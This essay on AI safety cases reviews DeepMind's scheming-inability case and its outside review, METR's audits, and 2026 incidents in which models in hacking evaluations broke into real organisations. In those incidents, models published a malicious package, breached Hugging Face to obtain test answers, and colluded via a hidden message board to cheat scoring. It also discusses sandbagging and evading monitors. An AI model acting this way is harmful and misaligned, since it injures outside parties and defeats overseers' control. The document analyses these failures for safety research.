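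Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify every compliant record whose complexity is above a certain level, but this does not follow. Suppose the policy is that a car must drive below 50 kilometres an hour, and a record contains a million random digits of sensor data and a speed of 30. The theorem prevents a verifier from proving that the record is complex, but the verifier can confirm that the car obeyed the limit by checking that 30 is less than 50, without knowing anything about the complexity of the digits.

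Some policies do pose a problem. For example, if a rule allows the AI to run only programs that eventually stop on every input, no sound verifier can recognise every such program. But the verifier can refuse any program it can't prove acceptable, which would make the AI less useful but ensure that no program that breaks the rule is approved. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro propose, instead of looking for one verifier that recognises all safe behaviour.

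### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI has changed direction. ARIA, a British government research agency, published the plan for its Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple, in early 2024. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the aim was to show that the most advanced AI could be economically useful in business and in safety-critical work.

In 2025 ARIA invited teams to apply to develop the machine-learning part of the system. The work had a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), and was to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA cancelled the call shortly before applications closed. In an interview published on 28 November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership said they would probably not have chosen any team. General AI models were improving so quickly that the programme expected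 them to supply many of the needed abilities anyway.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on mathematical tools for establishing that systems are safe, and on applying them to cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become a technical advisor, and Ammann now directs the programme. The cancellation is not evidence that the framework failed, because ARIA stopped the work before it began. But the planned team therefore never tested whether the three parts would work together in a demanding setting.

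Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program is much easier to describe exactly than a human body or an economy. In the discussion of Ammann's essay, one critic welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another participant disagreed, arguing that a developer whose most powerful model can be stolen has no control over how the thief uses it.

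## Google DeepMind's safety case and its outside review

Nobody has proved that a leading AI model is safe, so developers who release one argue mainly from tests. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit argument of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It is a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argued that the model was too limited to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals were.

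### Two abilities a schemer would need

The argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.
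3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm.

Phuong and colleagues set a high bar for stealth by comparing models with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company. If DeepMind oversees a model at least as closely as it oversees employees, the model would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed at sabotage.

If a schemer needs both abilities, the argument succeeds as long as the model lacks either one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Gemini has the stealth ability despite failing the stealth tests, and a 10% chance that it has the awareness despite failing the awareness tests. If the two errors are independent, the chance that it has both abilities is 1%. But a model might fail tests on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If there is a 5% chance that Gemini has both abilities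 and hid them, the chance that it has both is at least 5%. Sandbagging would be a common-cause failure, because it would make both sets of tests wrong at once.

### The results, and DeepMind's own doubts

Five tests measured stealth. In one, the model had to find a chance to subvert its task, remove the traces and escape detection. In another, it had to word forbidden content so that a monitoring program would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. Results were less reassuring on a test of steering a person's decision, where models succeeded undetected 35–56% of the time.

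In most of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model worked on a computer where it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Models did not reliably notice this and act on it.

Phuong and colleagues listed many weaknesses in their own case:

- A model might write code that its overseers can't understand, act too fast for them, or get more chances to do harm than any employee.
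- Overseers might check AI more loosely than people, because there is too much AI-written code to review or because close checking is expensive.
- The tests might be too specific to reveal what a model could do elsewhere.
- Sandbagging, or better supporting software in future, could mean that the model is more capable than its results suggest.
- The human scores used for comparison were few and unreliable.

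They nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future.

### Resolving doubts instead of adding them up

The Assurance 2.0 method (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is stricter about such lists. Engineers must search for defeaters, record them, and either resolve each one or knowingly accept it as residual doubt. They can resolve a defeater by showing it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument. A finished case should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

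The steps of the argument should also be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. Engineers usually have to add a claim to achieve this, and the added claim needs its own evidence. In DeepMind's case, one such claim would be that every route to severe harm requires both abilities.

Evidence must do more than fit a claim. It must also be less likely if the claim is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

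weight = (P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

Suppose a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with stealth fails it 5% of the time. A failure then has a weight of 0.9, which is strong evidence that the model lacks stealth. If half of all stealthy models would fail on purpose, a stealthy model fails 52.5% of the time and the weight drops to about 0.29. If all of them would, and they failed as often as models without stealth, the weight would be zero. Bloomfield and Rushby rarely recommend putting real numbers into the formula, but the question behind it is useful even without them.

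The alternative is to give each part of a safety case a probability and combine them, as assessors of reactor software do. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They doubted that anyone could reach such confidence in judgements about AI. A combined figure also leaves out doubts that nobody listed, and doesn't show whether the remaining 5% is many small doubts or one that someone could soon resolve.

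Counting defeaters does not solve the problem either. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that writes eight resolved defeaters out of ten as 8|10. A team that stopped looking after the first eight could report 8|8, which looks better even though the team searched less thoroughly.

The weak point of Assurance 2.0 is the word "credible", because a team with little imagination can easily believe that no credible doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that a different team write a counter-case, an argument against the main claim. This team has an easier task than the developers because it needs only one strong defeater.

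### What the outside reviewers found

Six people applied Assurance 2.0 to DeepMind's case, each working about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. They published the results in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett led the work, and Robin Bloomfield, who co-created Assurance 2.0, was one of the authors. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and for being open about the case's structure.

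The reviewers first struggled to work out what the safety case covered. Its main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which is broader than an argument about scheming. The paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case applied to "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees.

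It was also unclear which system the case covered. The reviewers described a typical deployment as having 11 components, including the AI model, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work, but DeepMind's tests covered only the AI model. An engineer might give a deployed model passwords or describe the company's network to it, so it wouldn't need to discover these itself. Several steps that each look harmless could also add up to a harmful plan that requires less stealth than the tests assumed.

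If either ability could be enough with this kind of help, the case has to show that the model lacks both. Using the earlier invented figures and assuming that mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one set of tests is wrong is 19%, compared with 1% for both. The same test results therefore support the case much less if the first step of the argument is false.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

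The reviewers cited two accidents to challenge the first step. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the ordinary checks without any stealth.

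Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it is a poor example. CrowdStrike is a better one, and it disproves the literal claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It doesn't show how much stealth a saboteur needs, but if a single honest mistake can do so much damage, a schemer might need only one harmful change that looks like a mistake.

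An appendix also mentions Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid unauthorised positions that cost it billions of euros in 2008. This case is closer to scheming than the two accidents and deserved more attention, because the trader deliberately deceived the people overseeing the work.

### Moderate and weak support

The reviewers rated the evidence in words instead of numbers because the tests overlapped and probabilities would have been very subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in a real deployment. They gave the same two ratings for situational awareness.

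Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on noticing that a configuration file had to change, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation well could also fail them because it was bad at using tools. Most tests took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up as a model stores information in memory. The reviewers thought that the only stealth tests that provided much support were those of covering tracks and evading a monitor.

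More tests of the same kind would not close the gap between the moderate and the weak rating. DeepMind would need either to test the complete system that its staff use, or to argue separately that a model that fails the existing tests would also fail in deployment.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. In each, they argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, without trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause harm.

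The first criticism concerns the use of test results. DeepMind made a claim about what the model could do, but its tests recorded only what the model did, and it offered no proof that the model was not sandbagging. The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot establish. That is a fair point about the method, but DeepMind never claimed a failure probability that low.

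In the second counter-case, the comparison with employees fails because an AI can produce more work than people can review, and every copy of a model may make the same mistake at once. People also come to trust a tool that usually works and check it less. If a model helps write the monitoring software, it can weaken the oversight that the safety case relies on. A later, more capable model could then exploit the weakness, though the reviewers rated the plausibility of this route as only low to moderate.

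The third counter-case is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. A model may change after testing, for example, so somebody has to control updates and repeat the tests. Somebody must also have the authority to stop a release when commercial pressure is strong. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint, that AI developers argue from a final round of tests instead of from decisions made throughout development.

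### No estimate of the remaining risk, and no clear expiry

DeepMind had already noted half of the 20 defeaters on the published list. The main problem was that its researchers had recorded their doubts without resolving them, estimating the remaining risk, or explaining why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, such a case is unfinished, so the reviewers did not try to assess overall confidence in it.

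DeepMind said the case should hold for immediate successors to the tested models within four months. But it didn't name a measurable event, such as a certain score on one of the tests, that would end the case sooner. This omission matters because DeepMind was trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings. Those improvements make the models more useful but also undermine an argument based on what they can't do. The reviewers recommend that developers list the changes that would require a new assessment, including model updates, jumps in ability and wider use.

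The review came out 11 months after the safety case, long after the four months were over, so it could help with later safety cases but not with the decision to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What DeepMind could answer

The reviewers asked DeepMind what its main claim meant, and understood that the wording was deliberately broad because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This weakens a possible reply from DeepMind, that its paper was about scheming and so accidents like CrowdStrike are beside the point. Narrowing the main claim to scheming would deal with much of the criticism based on such accidents.

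Another possible reply is that the paper was research and not the basis for a release. The reviewers couldn't tell which it was, and they applied the standard for a real deployment decision. DeepMind's summary document for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, which makes that standard reasonable but doesn't settle whether the paper was the basis for a release.

On sandbagging, DeepMind could argue that abilities usually grow gradually, so a model that can hide its abilities perfectly would probably come after models that tried and were caught, or that passed some of the tests. That is a sensible reason to worry less about a model that did badly in 2025. But this reasoning holds only if developers test often enough to see the intermediate stages and each new model's abilities don't jump too far.

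The reviewers had little access and worked mostly from published documents, apart from the clarification at the start and a chance for DeepMind to comment on a draft. Google may have detailed hazard analyses and strong internal controls that it did not publish, so the review shows what the public case failed to establish, not how dangerous the model was. The reviewers also set out to break the case, which is a good way to find flaws but not to estimate risk evenhandedly. Some of their objections concern notation, and one reviewer, a co-creator of Assurance 2.0, was likely to notice departures from it.

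More access would not remove every limit. Arguments that rest on overseeing a possibly uncooperative model hold only against the behaviour their testers considered.

### Reviewers who see more

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has had more access to Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". METR read unredacted drafts as well as the public version. It also saw an unredacted report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

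METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument about AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. It also points out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility the overall argument missed. An outsider can find this kind of mistake even in a well-documented case, because it lies in the choice of question rather than in the data. METR (2026) published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so METR could help improve the report as well as judge it.

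METR's access depends on the developer's cooperation. A reviewer often has to trust that the documents a company provides are complete, and reading them may not reveal that a safeguard has stopped working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Someone would have had to check the classifier in operation to catch the gap earlier.

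Outside review is becoming more common. In early 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, which published the results in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on what such reviews should cover or how companies should disclose and act on the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to private information so that they can publish conclusions outsiders can rely on. Such audits would suit DeepMind's case well, since its weakest premise is about internal oversight that outsiders can't see.

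### Recording doubts and understanding them

If reviewers find a defeater, somebody has to keep track of it when the system changes or the people who understood it leave. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things that a record of a defeater should include. A card for the sandbagging problem in DeepMind's case might look like this, with invented entries:

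| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The model may fail the tests on purpose |
| Who raised it? | The test team, and later the outside reviewers |
| When? | Before release, for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Where does it apply? | Both the stealth tests and the awareness tests |
| Why does it matter? | A model that hides an ability can get the same score as one that lacks it |
| How will the team handle it? | Train a copy to do its best on the tests, compare the scores, repeat for each new model, and record the risk that remains |

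DeepMind's case most obviously lacks the last entry. Gohar and colleagues applied their cards to two example systems but have not yet tested whether the cards help the people who use them.

A complete record is of little use if the person who approves the release does not understand it. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor, although others at Boeing knew. The problem may get worse as AI writes more of the documents, because a safety case can now look coherent even if nobody involved understands the system.

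In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers write a short safety case about their own understanding. Decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For DeepMind's case, a manager might have to predict what would happen to the conclusion if the model gained long-term memory.

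Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its product code. Working through the example led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They have not yet given the tests of understanding to real decision-makers.

### Whether companies will make stronger cases

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases for very powerful AI, at least if they build it soon. Such a case might have to show that the total risk of existential catastrophe is below about 0.25%. Greenblatt thinks a company would need to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments and have strong evidence that the models were not scheming. Even if that evidence looked very favourable, Greenblatt might still put the chance of scheming at about 3%. Oversight would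 then have to reduce the risk by a factor of 12, or some other argument would have to show that it was that much lower.

Greenblatt also expects that companies would go ahead without such a case, because a pause of several years would leave them behind their competitors. A relatively careful company might reduce overall danger by continuing to compete. On this view, researchers should concentrate on finding clear evidence of danger instead of building tests that can support a safety case but would not change anyone's decision if the results were bad.

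Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the two aims need not conflict. They see Greenblatt's criticism as a version of safety engineers' old worry that a safety case can become mere paperwork. But better safety-case practice would not remove the commercial pressure to go ahead.

The cases published so far partly support Greenblatt's doubt. DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risk, and Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" do not come close to showing that the risk is below 0.25%. The documents still have value, because outsiders found specific faults in both companies' arguments that the companies could correct. A developer could answer part of the objection by stating before testing which results would stop a release, and by giving someone outside the product team the authority to enforce that commitment.

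## Hacking tests that were wrongly believed to be offline

Safety tests can be dangerous. Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how well it can break into computers, and usually finds out by letting it try. In a capture-the-flag test, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag.

Models on general release come with classifiers, filters that block help with hacking. Developers switch these off for the tests, because otherwise a low score might show only that the filters work. They need to know what the model could do for someone who got around the filters, partly to decide how strong the filters should be. Developers therefore tell a capable model to attack something while it has fewer safeguards than usual. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*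 (2026) states that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Anthropic assumed its tests were contained, but for some of them this was false for months before anyone noticed.

### Six runs in 141,006

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic paused its own hacking tests and began searching them for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, it reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of them.

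All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, some machines in the environments were online, and neither company knew. The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
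- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose systems Claude then entered.
- In one run, an unreleased research model broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The lack of complaints before July was therefore no evidence that the tests were contained. Irregular said its own investigation was still under way (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026), so the detailed account of the misunderstanding comes from Anthropic.

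The first review had also missed some runs. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Its success in finding the known cases is some evidence that it would have found others like them.

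### Why the rate says little about the next run

Six in 141,006 runs is about 4 in 100,000. This rate is a poor estimate of the risk in the next run because the runs did not all have the same, independent chance of going wrong. Whether Claude could reach a real company depended mainly on whether the machines were online, and every run in a faulty environment shared that fault. Assessors of reactor software have a similar worry about tests that are not independent.

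Suppose that 1,000 of the runs took place in an environment that was online by mistake, and the rest in environments that were properly sealed. All six break-ins then came from those 1,000 runs, so the rate was 6 in 1,000 in the faulty environment and zero in the sealed ones. A developer who used the overall rate of 4 in 100,000 to plan another 1,000 runs would expect 0.04 break-ins, but if those runs used the faulty environment, the expected number would be six.

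The six runs also amount to only three separate events, because four of them repeated the same test and attacked the same company. Even three independent events would be compatible with a long-run average of between about 0.6 and 9 events in that many runs, and these three were not independent because the environments all came from one partner.

The rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. With the fourth incident, there were seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 in 100 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure, even though the number of known break-ins had gone up, because the wider search added a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely.

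A new model can also change the risk. Anthropic built a simulated test with a misconfigured task that couldn't be solved within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate measured with one model in a faulty environment will hold for the next. Checking whether the environment is isolated is more useful than relying on that rate.

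### One belief behind several protections

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Other layers could have prevented or limited the harm, but the belief that the environment was offline had weakened them or made them seem unnecessary.

| Protection | What happened to it |
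|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Anthropic switched them off, which was safe only if the network was sealed |
| The model's safety training | It was still in place, but the instructions gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise |
| Limits on what to attack | The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits |
| Live monitoring | Nobody was watching these runs as they happened |
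| Review afterwards | Anthropic generally checked only a sample of transcripts |

A developer who is sure that a test environment is offline might see no need for other safeguards, which can make a real attack much more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the environment is online by mistake, and that if it is, the agent will attack a real company unless something stops it. A clear instruction about what is off limits prevents 90% of attacks, and a live monitor blocks 90% of the rest. The chance of a successful attack is then one in 10,000 with both safeguards and one in 100 with neither.

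The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that there was no real harm. If a monitor misses every case where the model ignores its instructions, it adds no protection, and the chance in the example rises to one in 1,000. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch the behaviour reliably in its tests.

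### Checking isolation directly

Isolation is easier to check than most assumptions behind a safety argument. Before a run, the developer can have each machine in the test environment try to contact an outside server that the developer controls, and not start the run if a message arrives. This check doesn't require estimating how often models misbehave or waiting for a victim to report an attack.

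The check has to cover every machine. In the Mythos 5 and research-model incidents, Claude got online through systems it had reached during the exercise, so a check run only from the machine where it started might have passed. The developer also has to repeat the check, because someone may change the configuration between runs. It should try several kinds of connection, since a network may block one and allow another.

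When a test comes from an outside partner, somebody also has to be responsible for checking that it is offline. Anthropic and Irregular could each have discovered that the machines were online, but that was what they misunderstood. A signed statement from the partner that the environment was offline would have repeated the mistake, whereas trying to connect to the internet would probably have exposed it. One partner's mistake can also affect several developers. ITPro also attributed an incident at Meta to misconfigurations by Irregular.

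### Open on purpose, and sealed but broken

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in tests that it had deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted the tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and to let agents download tools. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model went beyond the test and took actions against real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The nine runs were not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.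 AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, ended all the runs within an hour, and has found no resulting harm. The assumption that failed was that a model with internet access would not use it against real people. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models broke out. They used a previously unknown software flaw to leave the environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the solutions to their test. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and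 collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned for METR during six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, also communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The test setup assumed that agents could reach neither the internet nor each other, and both assumptions were false. The cheating also threatened the test results, because one shared trick could raise the scores of hundreds of runs.

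A simple connection check would probably have caught the fault in Anthropic's tests. At AISI, it would only have confirmed what everyone already knew. OpenAI's environment could have passed the check, because it had no way out until the models found one. Inspecting an environment that has to contain a capable attacker therefore needs to include an attempt to break out.

### What the testers changed

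Anthropic's new rules for partners require that, before the real runs, the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape. People watch this test closely, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The partner must also verify the network settings before every evaluation and monitor each run live, ending it if the model goes out of bounds.

Two of the other rules deal with the task itself. Partners must confirm that it can be solved, because agents often look elsewhere when it can't. The research model started searching the internet after its assigned target shut down automatically, 24 hours into the test. The instructions must also state limits as orders instead of facts. If someone has misconfigured the network, "You do not have internet access" is false and encourages the model to misread whatever it finds. "You should not access the internet" still applies in that case,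 so this protection doesn't depend on the network being configured correctly.

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models until these practices were in place. It also found other misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access, and is adding live monitoring and finer network controls. It has also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) found no evidence in an initial scan of its own tests that agents had hacked outsiders, and said it would publish more detail.

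METR agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and transcripts for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings yet.

### Operations or conduct

Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs the model during a test. On this view, the models did as they were told, but Anthropic had given them a false picture of their surroundings. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) also attributes the incidents to the set-up, because the environment was online by accident and no model had decided to break out.

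By September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Its researchers now faulted the models for biased reasoning about whether the systems were real and for being willing to risk harm to finish the task.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. The researchers took the output of each action in its run and showed it, without the context, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that its target might be real, but it went on attacking about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when told outright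 in a message that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the task's limits made it stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

The research model's conduct is harder to judge. It stopped on its own, which Anthropic had at first presented as an encouraging sign. When the researchers replayed the run from around that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when they changed the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it always quit soon after its target shut down. This supports the operational explanation, because the original test had not given it that option.

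The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and a more careful model would not have attacked real companies in an open one. They differ over whether to rely on isolation or on the model's conduct. An engineer can check a network connection in seconds, but one instance of good behaviour proves little, as the research model's 5.5% shows. AISI (2026) likewise says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Isolation is not available for agents in ordinary use, which often need the internet, so their conduct matters more.

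To study this conduct safely, AISI now uses tests in which another AI model simulates everything the agent encounters, so no action can affect anyone. In such tests, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newer model attempted forbidden attacks more often than its predecessors. A model that says its victims are simulated is correct in these tests, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against excusing its attacks for that reason. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. An evaluator who excused every attack that came with a claim of simulation would also have excused the real attack on the security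 company.
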